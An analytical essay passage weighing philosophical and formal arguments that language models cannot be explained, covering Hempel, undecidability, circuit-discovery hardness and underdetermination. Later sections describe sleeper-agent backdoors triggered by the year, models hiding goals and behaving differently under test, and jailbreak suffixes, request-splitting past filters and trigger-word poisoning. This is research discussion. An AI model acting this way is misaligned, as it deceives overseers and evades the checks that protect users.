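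An explanation of a whole model would therefore have to leave out most of the detail, as the pressure of a gas leaves out the paths of its molecules. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect such explanations to exist. They argue that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can record every parameter and activation. They compare a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the world. They propose a theory of training that predicts overall quantities, such as the loss, and hope it will support the study of individual mechanisms as physics supports biology. Such a theory would not by itself explain how a particular model answers a particular question.

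Cammarata's new version of InceptionV1, an image classifier, may be the closest thing to an explained model. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. Nobody has made a similar claim about a language model of a size used in practice.

How much of a model researchers need to explain depends on what they want to know. They can learn how a model answered the question about Dallas from just the relevant circuit and some good interventions, but to be sure that a model has no hidden goal, they would need to know that they had not overlooked anything. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only a "very modest" reason to think the model safe, because there is a significant chance that they would have missed a problem.

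## Whether what cannot be predicted can be explained

The fourth step of the argument is that people cannot explain what they cannot predict or derive from a system's parts. This seems false, because investigators explain air crashes that nobody foresaw. But many philosophers of science once thought that explanation and prediction were closely linked, and their reasons are the best support for this step.

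### The thesis that explanation and prediction match

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as a deduction from particular facts and general laws to a description of the event being explained.

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises quickly. The facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they imply that the glass will expand first, leaving the mercury more room, and that the mercury will then warm up and expand more than the glass did.

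Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation to deduce a description of the event from testable, true premises, including a law that the deduction needs. They pointed out that a scientific prediction has the same form, except that we start from the premises instead of looking for premises to explain an event we already know about. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises, "if taken account of in time", could have served to predict the event. By this standard, saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed is not enough, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

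In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel split the thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction, and left open the second, that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation. The argument about language models depends only on the first. If every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, then an event that could not have been predicted has no adequate explanation.

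But Hempel claimed only that an explanation is a potential prediction, meaning that someone who had known all the facts and laws beforehand could have predicted the event. He did not claim that anyone could actually have known them. Developers who fail to forecast an ability usually lack some of the facts, such as what a particular seed will lead to, or have not found the relevant law. Hempel's thesis would rule out an explanation only if the ability stayed unpredictable even to someone who knew all the facts and laws. Abilities that come from training are not unpredictable in this way, because a full record of a run is enough to reproduce the model. So even if Hempel was right, the fourth step does not follow from the third.

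His standard may even be too easy to meet. If such a record implies the finished model, it arguably explains every ability the model has. Few people would be satisfied with that explanation, because they want a description of what the model learned that is much shorter than the run. This is reasonable, but failing to forecast an ability is not evidence that they can't have such a description.

### Explanations that depend on hindsight

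The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the thesis in a 1959 article on evolutionary theory, arguing that biologists can explain the past satisfactorily even where they could not have predicted it. Suppose a lowland floods, and only one of two similar rodent species survives because only it can swim. Its swimming explains its survival, but no biologist could have predicted this, because nobody knew the flood was coming. Stephen Toulmin similarly argued in 1961 that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species, yet scientists rightly thought it explained a great deal.

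Hempel replied that people confuse the story of evolution with the theory. A narrative in which dinosaurs appear and later die out explains neither event. To explain the extinction, biologists need the theory of natural selection and many hypotheses about the dinosaurs' environment and competitors. If these are specific enough to make the extinction at least probable, someone who had known them in time could have predicted it. The same reply works for the rodents, since the flood is part of the explanation.

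This saves only the conditional form of the thesis, which doesn't help the argument about language models. It also has little to do with how historical scientists work. According to Cleland, in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*, they often accept a hypothesis about a particular past event without any successful prediction, and rarely reject one because a prediction failed.

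Hempel accepted that an event is sometimes our only evidence for part of its explanation. When a bridge collapses, investigators may rule out overloading and outside damage and find signs of metal fatigue. Their only evidence that the fatigue was bad enough to bring the bridge down is that it came down. Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing". He did not consider them circular, because the collapse is evidence for one of the premises and is not a premise itself.

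He thought some of them could later turn into real predictions. Strong ultraviolet light often does not lead to skin cancer, so doctors can't predict cancer from exposure alone. If an exposed person does develop it, doctors can infer that this person was unusually sensitive to radiation. At first the cancer is the only evidence of the sensitivity, but researchers might one day find a separate test for it.

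Research on language models has already gone through both stages. Baherwani and colleagues needed hindsight to find the attention heads behind an ability, but could then test their explanation by patching an earlier checkpoint, which investigators of a collapsed bridge can't do. Researchers first found induction heads in trained models and only later worked out a formula for when they form.

### Explaining an improbable outcome

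Not all explanations are deductions from strict laws. Hempel accepted statistical explanations, in which the premises only make the event probable, as a type in their own right. But he still required them to show that the event "was to be expected", at least with reasonable probability.

Scriven's best-known counterexample is paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain. Only people with syphilis get it, and most of them never do. If a patient develops paresis, the earlier infection seems to explain it. Yet a doctor who knew only about the infection should have predicted that the patient would not get paresis. Hempel answered that the infection alone does not explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes.

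Other philosophers gave up the requirement of high probability. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1969 that when a chance process produces an unlikely result, we understand it just as well as a likely one. If a weighted coin lands heads nine times out of ten and this time lands tails, we know as much about how that happened as we would if it had landed heads. In the theory that Wesley Salmon developed, a factor is relevant to an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability:

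P(outcome | background and factor) ≠ P(outcome | background)

An explanation lists the relevant factors and the probability they give the outcome, whether high or low. So syphilis helps explain paresis, because no one develops paresis without it.

Peter Railton wanted the probability to come from a theory of the mechanism. In his 1978 account, a physicist who explains why a uranium atom decayed first derives the atom's tiny chance of decaying from quantum theory, then adds that the atom did decay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* sketch a simpler causal condition, using a radioactive source that may or may not kill a cat. If the cat dies, the source explains its death if the cat would otherwise have lived and the source also has some chance, not necessarily a high one, of killing on other occasions.

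This dispute applies to abilities that depend on the random seed. Suppose that 30 percent of training runs at a certain network size produce a network that can add long numbers, that much smaller networks never can, and that one run at this size succeeds. Hempel would say that the network's size does not explain the success, because failure was more likely. Salmon would say that size helps to explain it, because size changed the odds.

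I think most of the disagreement disappears once we ask what the success is being compared with. 

The network's size explains why it learned to add when a much smaller network did not, but not why it succeeded when another network of the same size, with a different seed, failed. Similarly, buying a ticket explains why a lottery winner did better than people who never entered, but not why he did better than the other ticket holders.

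For the uranium atom, the second kind of question may have no answer, because standard quantum theory contains no hidden fact that separates the atoms that decay from those that don't. The question does have an answer for the two networks, because they started from different parameters and every later difference follows by arithmetic. A short account of where they diverged may be hard to find, but researchers have something to look for. Physicists do not regard radioactive decay as unknowable, and the randomness of training is a much smaller obstacle to understanding.

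### Six cases

Prediction and explanation come apart in both directions:

| Case | Can people predict it? | Can people explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| A solar eclipse | Yes, centuries ahead | Yes |
| The position of a double pendulum after a minute | No | Yes |
| A storm after the barometer falls | Fairly well | Not by citing the barometer |
| The extinction of a species | Rarely | Often, at least in part |
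| The final loss of a language model | Yes, closely | Only in part |
| A sudden ability of a language model | Often not | In some cases |

Eclipses fit Hempel's thesis best, since astronomers use the same laws and positions to explain an eclipse as to predict one. Hempel noted that even predicting an eclipse requires a premise about the future, for example that no unexpected comet will disturb the system.

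A double pendulum is one rod hanging from the end of another. Newton's laws give its acceleration at every moment, but small errors grow quickly. If an error in the angle triples every second, an error of a millionth of a degree grows to a whole degree in less than 13 seconds, and measuring the angle a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about six seconds. Nobody can predict where the rods will be after a minute. But someone who films the pendulum can explain why the lower rod flipped over at a particular moment by looking at its speed and position just before.

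A barometer can predict a storm without explaining it. Low air pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm, so pushing the needle down by hand will not cause a storm. Hempel's example was Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. Doctors can use them to predict the fever but would not say that the spots explain it. Hempel suspected that this was because the rule might have exceptions. A better reason is that the virus causes both, so removing the spots would not prevent the fever. Researchers intervene on a model's attention heads for a similar reason, to check whether the heads cause a behavior or only accompany it.

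Developers can forecast a language model's loss by fitting a curve, but they cannot yet fully explain why the curve has the shape it does. Simon and colleagues list the exponents of scaling laws among the field's open problems, because no theory can yet derive them reliably from the data and the design of the network. Kepler similarly described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

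The fourth step is therefore false as a general rule. Its defenders need a reason why language models in particular can't be explained, and Worden and Cheng each offer one.

### Worden's lookup table

Worden starts from engineering. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers can trust a device beyond the cases they have tested only if they have a tractable theory of it, which predicts its output from its input. A steam locomotive, for instance, stays on its rails except in very rare circumstances, so engineers need not study how it would behave on a beach.
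2. A theory deserves belief only if it accounts for more information than it contains.
3. The only possible theory of a large neural network is the list of its connection weights, which contains billions of unrelated facts.
4. The only way to use such a list is to run the network on each input. Nobody can deduce anything general from it, because a tiny change in the input might completely change the output.
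5. So when a network passes a test, "it has only passed that test case, and nothing more".

Worden illustrates this with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table. Nobody knows where the table came from. The program passes 120 tests, but any untested entry could be wrong. Worden considers the objection that each success should make us more confident, and replies that a theory this complex might start with such a low probability that no finite number of successes would make it likely.

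This is a good argument against concluding that every entry is right, but the tests can still give information about the other entries. If the 120 questions were a random sample of those that users will ask, and more than 2.5 percent of all answers were wrong, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no errors. With 3,000 successes, the same reasoning limits the error rate to about 0.1 percent. Opinion polls work in this way without any theory of how voters' brains work. Hempel noted that on some theories of statistics such inferences do need a general assumption, namely that the sample is random. But that assumption is about how the testers chose the questions, and they don't need to know anything about the table's structure.

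Worden seems to rely on this kind of inference too, in allowing that a network might be worth using for medical diagnosis if it does better than doctors in the same circumstances. Nobody could know that about future patients without extrapolating from past ones. (Worden adds that a critic could raise many objections in any such case, and that the safety argument must rest on the controls around the network.)

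The third premise is the weakest. A table that nobody has explained may still have a short theory that nobody has found. If the table covers every pair of numbers up to 1,000, a computer can compare all million entries with the true products in moments. If they match, "it multiplies" is a complete and very short theory of the table. Worden's example rules this out by assuming that we know nothing else about the entries, but researchers can examine a network's weights as closely as they like.

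Researchers have found a short theory of one network, the one that adds modulo 113. The network got nearly all of the 8,938 unfamiliar pairs right, which was already evidence of some structure, since guessing would have got only about 79 right and a list of unrelated facts would not have produced that score. Language models are vastly larger, and there is still no such theory for most of what they do. But Worden's premise is about whether such a theory is possible, and Worden supports it only by describing the weights as they look before analysis.

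### Cheng's expert systems

In the 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems. They interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and wrote down their knowledge as rules of the form "if this, then that". Cheng uses the failure of this programme in a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
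3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the second step.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture.

The argument reaches a contradiction only because "expert system" changes its meaning between the third and fourth steps. The historical evidence that rule systems are weaker than language models covers only systems that people wrote by hand. Rules extracted from a trained model, if someone could extract them, would by definition be as capable as the model.

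The conclusion also goes further than the proof. If a full explanation is impossible, then at least one thing about the model has no explanation, but that need not be the valuable part. For example, addition is valuable, and researchers have explained how one network does it.

Cheng's separate reason for thinking that the rules cannot exist is that everything depends on everything else in a continuous way, while language, logic and mathematics work with separate symbols. The problem, in Cheng's view, is not that there are too many rules to write down. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox perfectly but can't put his skill into words. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used.

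But separate symbols can describe continuous things. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, yet it describes the pull of every planet on every other, which changes constantly as they move. Cheng cites researchers who describe human movement with differential equations, and takes their work as support for the claim because the equations have no equivalent in "if-then" rules. One could equally call the equations a readable explanation of the skill. A language model on a digital computer is also less continuous than a butcher's wrist, because it stores every parameter with a limited number of digits. Its program and parameters already form a complete set of exact rules, but the set is too long for anyone to take in, which is the problem of quantity that Cheng wanted to set aside.

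Cheng's view is still partly right. Simon and colleagues agree that meaningful categories are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by the brightness of each pixel, and they point out that this is why people invented deep learning. But an explanation of an image classifier does not have to contain such a formula. Cammarata feels that he mostly understands his classifier because he knows what its neurons detect and how they combine.

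Cheng also considers whether AI could do the explaining, and rejects the idea of using a larger model to explain a smaller one because someone would then have to explain the larger model. This does not follow either. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, and researchers could score them by how well they predicted the neurons' activity, without knowing how GPT-4 had produced them. (Cheng's argument that a model can't explain itself relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which belongs with the formal proofs.)

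### Whether an explanation has to be complete

Worden wants a theory that covers every input, and Cheng defines a full explanation as one that does. Hardly any explanation in science would meet this standard. Our explanation of gas pressure, for example, would fall short if it also had to give the path of each molecule.

Hempel's examples suggest that it is more useful to ask what exactly needs explaining. Suppose that someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time. Either the heat or the stretching is enough to explain why the rod got longer, but neither alone explains how much longer it got. Hempel therefore considered an explanation complete or incomplete only relative to a particular description of the event.

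Hempel called an explanation partial if it accounts for something less specific than the event it is meant to explain. Sigmund Freud once wrote "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes for September, and explained the slip by his wish that a patient due on that date would come sooner. Hempel said this explains at best why Freud made some slip that expressed the wish, but not why he made that particular one.

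Many explanations of language models are partial in this sense. The features for Texas and for capitals explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but not the exact probability it gave to "Austin", which most people who ask about the answer don't need to know.

It is also doubtful that every explanation must include general laws. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of these debates, gives the example of a car radiator that burst because someone left the car outside without antifreeze on a very cold night. Hempel would say this explanation leaves out an obvious law about freezing water. Scriven thought it was already complete, and that the law was needed only to defend it if someone had doubts. If Scriven was right, researchers can explain one of a model's answers by finding what caused it, even before anyone has a general theory of such models.

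Cheng would accept much of this. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* says that interpretability research should aim to build local causal understanding and reduce the most dangerous blind spots. Given that concession, the claim that the models are unexplainable means only that nobody will ever have a complete, readable account of everything they do. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than that they are unknowable.

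### The case for a theory

Simon and colleagues think a general theory is possible too. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, since few sciences start with such complete access to what they study.

Part of their evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. One type is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear operation between them. The smallest example has two layers with one parameter each, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies its input by s = w₁w₂, and training should bring s to some target a. If both parameters start at the same small positive value and the steps are tiny, gradient descent on the squared error gives

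ds/dt = 2s(a − s)

where t measures training time in suitable units. The solution is

s(t) = a / (1 + (a/s₀ − 1) e^(−2at))

where s₀ is the value of s at the start. While s is close to zero it hardly grows, because its rate of growth is proportional to s itself. Then it rises steeply and levels off at a. With a = 1 and s₀ = 0.001, it gets halfway at t = 3.5. With s₀ = 0.000001, it gets halfway only at t = 6.9. In both cases it takes about 2.2 units of time to go from 10 to 90 percent of the target.

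This small network learns suddenly after a long delay, and if its starting value is random, so is the timing of the jump. One line of mathematics explains all of this. Someone who knows the starting value, s₀, can calculate when the jump will come, and someone who knows only how likely each starting value is can calculate how likely the jump is to come at any given time. So suddenness and chance don't by themselves prevent explanation. But this network can learn only to multiply by a constant, and a language model's jumps may have a different cause.

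Other results apply to networks that people use in practice. Engineers have to choose a step size for training, and with the usual settings the best one shrinks as networks get wider. A theory of very wide networks shows how to rescale the settings so that the best step size stays nearly the same. Engineers can then find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory strictly concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain how well the method works on real ones.

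They also reply to several reasons for doubting that a theory is possible:

- **Researchers have tried for decades and failed.** Simon and colleagues answer that the large networks worth studying are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop.
- **The networks that theorists understand are primitive.** They accept that it will take a long time to build up to language models, but point out that theories of small parts, such as the step size, are already useful.
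- **What matters is how a model behaves, and a theory of its parameters is too detailed to show this.** They expect to need research at several levels, much as people study living things through physics, biology and psychology.
- **AI will understand itself before people do.** They think it more likely that people and AI systems will make the breakthroughs together.

These replies are good reasons not to treat the lack of a theory as proof that none can exist. They are weaker evidence that a theory of language models will arrive, since success with small parts may not extend to the whole. The last objection counts against the sceptics, because an AI could find a theory only if one existed.

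### Averages and single answers

Worden's worry still applies in a narrower form. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of what happens on average to strict limits on the worst case, and they expect their theory to fail in many small, specially built or otherwise unusual cases. Suppose such a theory correctly predicted that a model would give a harmful answer to one question in 100,000. A service that handles ten million questions a day would then produce about 100 harmful answers daily, and the theory would not identify them in advance. Attackers also don't choose their questions at random, so the average is little help in predicting how often they will succeed.

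Park makes a related complaint that researchers have no systematic theory of how large networks form concepts or why some abilities appear abruptly. They have found circuits, features and scaling curves, but Park says that "fragments are not a theory". This is a fair description of what researchers have achieved so far, but it doesn't rule out a theory later. Park wants the United States to support the mathematicians who could help develop the missing concepts, which would make little sense if the task were impossible.

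An explanation of a mechanism can do better than an average because it can apply to each input separately. Researchers could check the explanation of modular addition against every pair of numbers, but a language model has too many possible inputs to check this way. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. To guarantee that a model will never give a certain kind of answer, someone would need a proof that covers all possible prompts at once.

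## What the impossibility proofs show

Several authors have argued that nobody can ever prove such a guarantee, or even explain what a model has learned. Their arguments come from logic, philosophy and the study of how long computations take. Some of the theorems they use are beyond dispute, but each applies to a real model only if the model meets its assumptions.

### Undecidability

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program H existed, a programmer could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong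 in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost everything else about a program's behaviour. If some programs have a certain property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, such as printing a secret password, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. If a checker could always tell whether a program prints the password, we could use it to learn whether any program P stops. We would write a new program that runs P, ignores its output and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

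Rice's theorem concerns a single method that has to work for every program, so it does not imply that any particular program is beyond understanding. Nor does it show, as some people conclude, that interpretability research can never give a complete account of a large network. Engineers have proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels do what they should, partly by writing them in a way that made a proof possible. The theorem also allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes returns "unknown".

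The proof also assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, whereas a language model accepts a limited amount of text and always finishes computing a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 100,000 tokens of text, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. A program could in principle run the model on all of them and list its answers. No real computer will ever do this because it would take too much computation, but "unknowable in principle" was supposed to mean unknowable with any amount of computing power.

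*Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) discusses a proof by Glukhov and colleagues that no procedure can reliably censor a model's output. Spelda and Stritecky consider the proof, which is based on Rice's theorem, important but difficult to apply to real models. Glukhov and colleagues also described a more practical problem, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into several harmless-looking ones and combines the answers. A filter that checks each request separately may miss this.

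Undecidability becomes more relevant when a model runs in a loop, keeps notes in files and uses other programs. With unlimited storage, such an agent could run any computation a computer can, so the halting problem applies to the whole system. Suppose someone tells an agent to search for a counterexample to an unproved claim about whole numbers, and to delete a folder if it finds one. Even someone who understood the network perfectly could not say whether the agent will ever delete the folder without settling whether the claim is true.

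Real storage is finite, but this hardly helps, because a single kilobyte of notes can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different states. Engineers can avoid the problem by restricting the agent. If they stop it after a thousand steps, nobody has to work out whether it would have run forever. If they deny it permission to delete folders, it can't delete any, whatever it computes, as long as the permission system has no flaws.

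Cheng's argument that a model can't explain itself uses a related theorem. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in any consistent theory that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. But an explanation of how a model adds doesn't have to prove every truth about numbers. A program can print its own complete code, and stronger axioms may prove what weaker ones can't. Even if a model couldn't explain itself, people or another model might be able to explain it.

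### Evidence that fits more than one function

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, made a different argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it in Scientific American:

1. People can put a language model in endlessly many situations, so it could have learned any of endlessly many functions. (A function here is a complete rule for how to respond.)
2. Researchers can examine only a tiny share of these situations. They have never tested a model that really had power over humanity, for example, and could not do so safely.
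3. Whatever they find will fit endlessly many functions, including misaligned ones, which conflict with what people want.
4. So no research can establish whether a model is misaligned until it misbehaves, when it may be too late.

Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Before that date, all the evidence fits both rules. The date has since passed without a takeover, but that eliminates only the second rule, and anyone can write another with a later date.

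The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about emeralds in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if it is green and first examined before a chosen future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. Goodman concluded that good reasoning from evidence needs more than a match with past observations, not that we know nothing about emeralds. Philosophers still disagree about what else it needs.

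If Arvan's argument worked as it stands, it would also show that we can't know bridges and drugs are safe. Fifty years of safe traffic are consistent with both "this bridge holds" and "this bridge holds until next Tuesday". A successful drug trial is consistent with the drug becoming poisonous in 2030. Engineers and doctors can't rule out these possibilities by logic alone, but they have good reasons to ignore them, because nothing they know about steel or the drug would make either change on a particular date.

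Knowing how many bad functions exist also doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will learn one. The modular addition network could have given about 10¹⁸˒³⁵⁰ different sets of answers to the pairs it had not seen in training and still fitted its training examples perfectly, and only one of those sets is entirely correct. If training picked among them at random, the network would have had no realistic chance of doing as well as it did. Training strongly favours some functions over others, though nobody has shown that it always favours the ones people want.

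Language models can learn something like grue. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Spelda and Stritecky note that such hidden behaviour can survive further training meant to remove it. The researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment is weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce it.

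Arvan would probably answer that bridges and drugs, unlike language models, can't recognise a test. In Scientific American, he argues that a model with misaligned goals would do best to hide them from its developers, and that models already notice when researchers are testing them and sometimes conceal what they can do. If so, passing a test is weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. This is a serious objection to relying on behavioural tests, but it rests on facts about models' goals and abilities, which researchers can investigate, and doesn't follow logically from having limited evidence.

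Evidence from inside the network changes the case considerably, because a model's fixed parameters already determine how it will respond to every possible input, whereas nothing in an emerald tells us its colour after some future date. One set of parameters can't implement both of Arvan's rules. A model that followed the second would need some way to detect the date or its own power, and some connection from there to lying, both of which researchers can look for. They can also write a future date into the prompt, since a model learns the date only from its training and its input.

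A test that convincingly simulates a model having power over humanity would be much harder to build, but researchers may not have to fool the model completely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well on safety tests but sometimes misbehaved after researchers subtracted the pattern connected with recognising tests. This supports Arvan's complaint that tests can mislead, but it also shows that researchers can uncover a hidden tendency before it causes harm.

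Arvan could reply that researchers identify internal patterns by watching them on a limited number of inputs, so the interpretations have the same problem as the tests. This is why he rejects Anthropic's claim to have mapped a model's concepts. The reply is partly right, because a pattern labelled "honesty" may represent something else in unusual situations, and nobody can yet check a large model thoroughly enough to rule out a hidden trigger. But when an explanation correctly predicts the effects of new interventions, researchers can rule out many other explanations that would have predicted something else. Further training could also give the model new goals, and researchers would then have to examine it again.

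Arvan recommends controlling AI as societies control people, through police, the military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. This may be sensible, but it also relies on limited evidence, because a model that has responded to deterrence so far might later stop. If past evidence can justify these controls, it can also justify some confidence in tests and explanations.

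### The cost of finding a circuit

Finding the right explanation could still take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with network size. They analysed multi-layer perceptrons, which are made of layers of neurons and are also an important component of transformers.

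One problem in these proofs is to find a circuit, meaning a set of at most u neurons, that gives the same output as the whole network on one input. A computer can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one can be much harder. A network with 1,000 neurons contains about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 10²⁵ years to check them all.

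Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a solution to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers, and no fast method can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest possible size. Several related problems are also hard, such as finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set to patch.

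If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, even checking a proposed circuit becomes hard, because someone has to show that no input makes the two differ. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers sometimes find circuits that match a model well on a test set but fail on other text.

These are worst-case results, meaning that no fast method works on every network, including artificial ones that encode difficult logic puzzles. A typical trained network might be much easier to analyze. Scheduling and chip design also involve NP-complete problems, and programs often solve large practical cases because those cases have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit problems into standard logic puzzles and use existing solvers.

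Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful that trained networks are generally easy, because current search methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that don't behave as expected. They still say their results should not "paralyze" interpretability research, and they identify useful problems that a computer can solve quickly. One is to find neurons that respond strongly to every example in one group and weakly to every example in another. Another is to find a circuit that reproduces the output on one input, together with at least one neuron that the circuit needs.

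A simple way to find such a circuit is to remove neurons from the full network one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. If removing every neuron would change the output, this takes at most as many steps as there are neurons. The remaining circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, so it may not be the shortest explanation. But it works on that input, and the researcher knows one neuron whose removal will break it. A popular automatic method for finding circuits works similarly, which may be why its results are often useful but untidy.

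An explanation doesn't have to use the smallest possible circuit. Nanda and colleagues recognised the mathematics a network was using for modular addition, and so explained it without searching through every set of neurons. The hardness results make a fully automatic, always reliable search for minimal circuits unlikely, but they don't rule out finding good explanations one at a time.

### Several explanations of one network

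A successful search may find too many explanations. Méloux and colleagues, who also warned about convincing explanations of untrained networks, investigated this in 2025. They trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Then they listed every explanation of a certain kind instead of stopping at the first one that worked.

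In one network, 85 different circuits reproduced XOR without an error. On average, each circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations as a combination of simple logical operations, for a total of over 45,000 explanations. When the researchers instead chose an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms fitted, and that a single algorithm could fit in several places.

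Different algorithms can agree on every answer. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round. Both are correct in all four cases, but their intermediate steps differ. If one explanation of a network assigns a neuron the function of checking whether both inputs are 1, and another assigns it a different function, they can't both be literally right about that neuron.

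Arvan's argument depended on situations that nobody had examined. Here the researchers could examine all four inputs and every parameter, but they still could not settle on one explanation, because the usual standards for a good explanation were too weak to choose between the candidates. More testing can't solve this problem, because there are no other inputs to test.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so an interpretation has to match each neuron's activity in just four cases, which makes the large number of interpretations less surprising. A harder task would give researchers more ways to rule out wrong interpretations, but a larger network would also contain more candidates. We therefore can't infer from the XOR count how many explanations a language model's ability has. Researchers can rule out some explanations by requiring them to predict what happens when internal activity is changed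 in ways that ordinary inputs never change it.

Whether the choice between the remaining explanations matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Two explanations that predict the same result for every intervention an engineer might make are equally useful to the engineer. But if one explanation implies that a model is answering honestly and another implies that it is only imitating honesty during tests, researchers need an experiment that can distinguish between them.

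### Mistakes that nobody can bound in advance

Spelda and Stritecky ask whether anyone can calculate beforehand how many mistakes a model will make when it responds to a prohibited request. They treat writing a safe response as a guessing game. At each step, a learner guesses whether a token belongs to the safe response, then finds out whether the guess was right. The learner knows the possible safe responses but not which one is correct.

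The Littlestone dimension of the set of possible responses is the number of mistakes that even the best learner can't avoid in the worst case. Suppose there are eight possible responses. If they cover every way of including or leaving out three tokens, the learner's guess about each token could be wrong, so the dimension is 3. If each of the eight responses instead contains a different one of eight tokens, the learner can always guess "not included" and be wrong at most once, so the dimension is 1.

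Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved in 2017 that no fast algorithm can calculate or approximate this dimension for every set, even when given a complete table of which tokens belong to which responses. Their proof relies on an unproved but widely used assumption about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. The time needed grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of the problem. This is slower than exponential growth but still impractical. For n = 1,000, using base-2 logarithms, it is about 10³⁰ steps.

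Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people who don't know the safe responses, and can only prompt the model and look up single tokens, can't predict how many mistakes it will make. They call this "safety symmetry" because attackers also can't calculate how to break the model's safety training predictably. They think this could be good for safety if developers test their models well and keep the safe responses private.

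The prediction is easier for someone who knows the response. In a small demonstration, Spelda and Stritecky asked GPT-4o what follows from the difficulty of computing the dimension, and chose a sentence from the 2017 paper as the preferred answer. GPT-4o first gave an acceptable answer in different words. When they attached the paper, GPT-4o began its answer with the chosen sentence, as they had predicted. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same. A false hint based on that sentence then led GPT-4o to a wrong answer. A few prompts can illustrate the idea but can't test a claim about how computing time grows.

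The theorem is sound, but its connection with real models is weak. A language model does not find out after each token whether a safe response would have contained it. Spelda and Stritecky also equate the dimension with the response's length in tokens, but the example of eight responses shows that a long list of tokens can have a dimension of 1. The dimension describes the worst case for an ideal learner, not how often a particular model goes wrong, which testers can estimate from a random sample of requests, as they could with Worden's multiplication table.

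Attackers don't need to calculate the dimension either. Spelda and Stritecky describe automatic searches for strings of text that, when added to a prohibited request, make a model comply. These strings often work on several models. The symmetry also fails if an attacker has tampered with the training. People who rate a model's answers could reward harmful ones whenever the request contains a secret trigger word. They would then know how to get harmful answers, and auditors would not know what to look for. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible. They claim only that an attacker who doesn't know a model's safe response will find it hard to steer the model precisely towards the opposite of that response.

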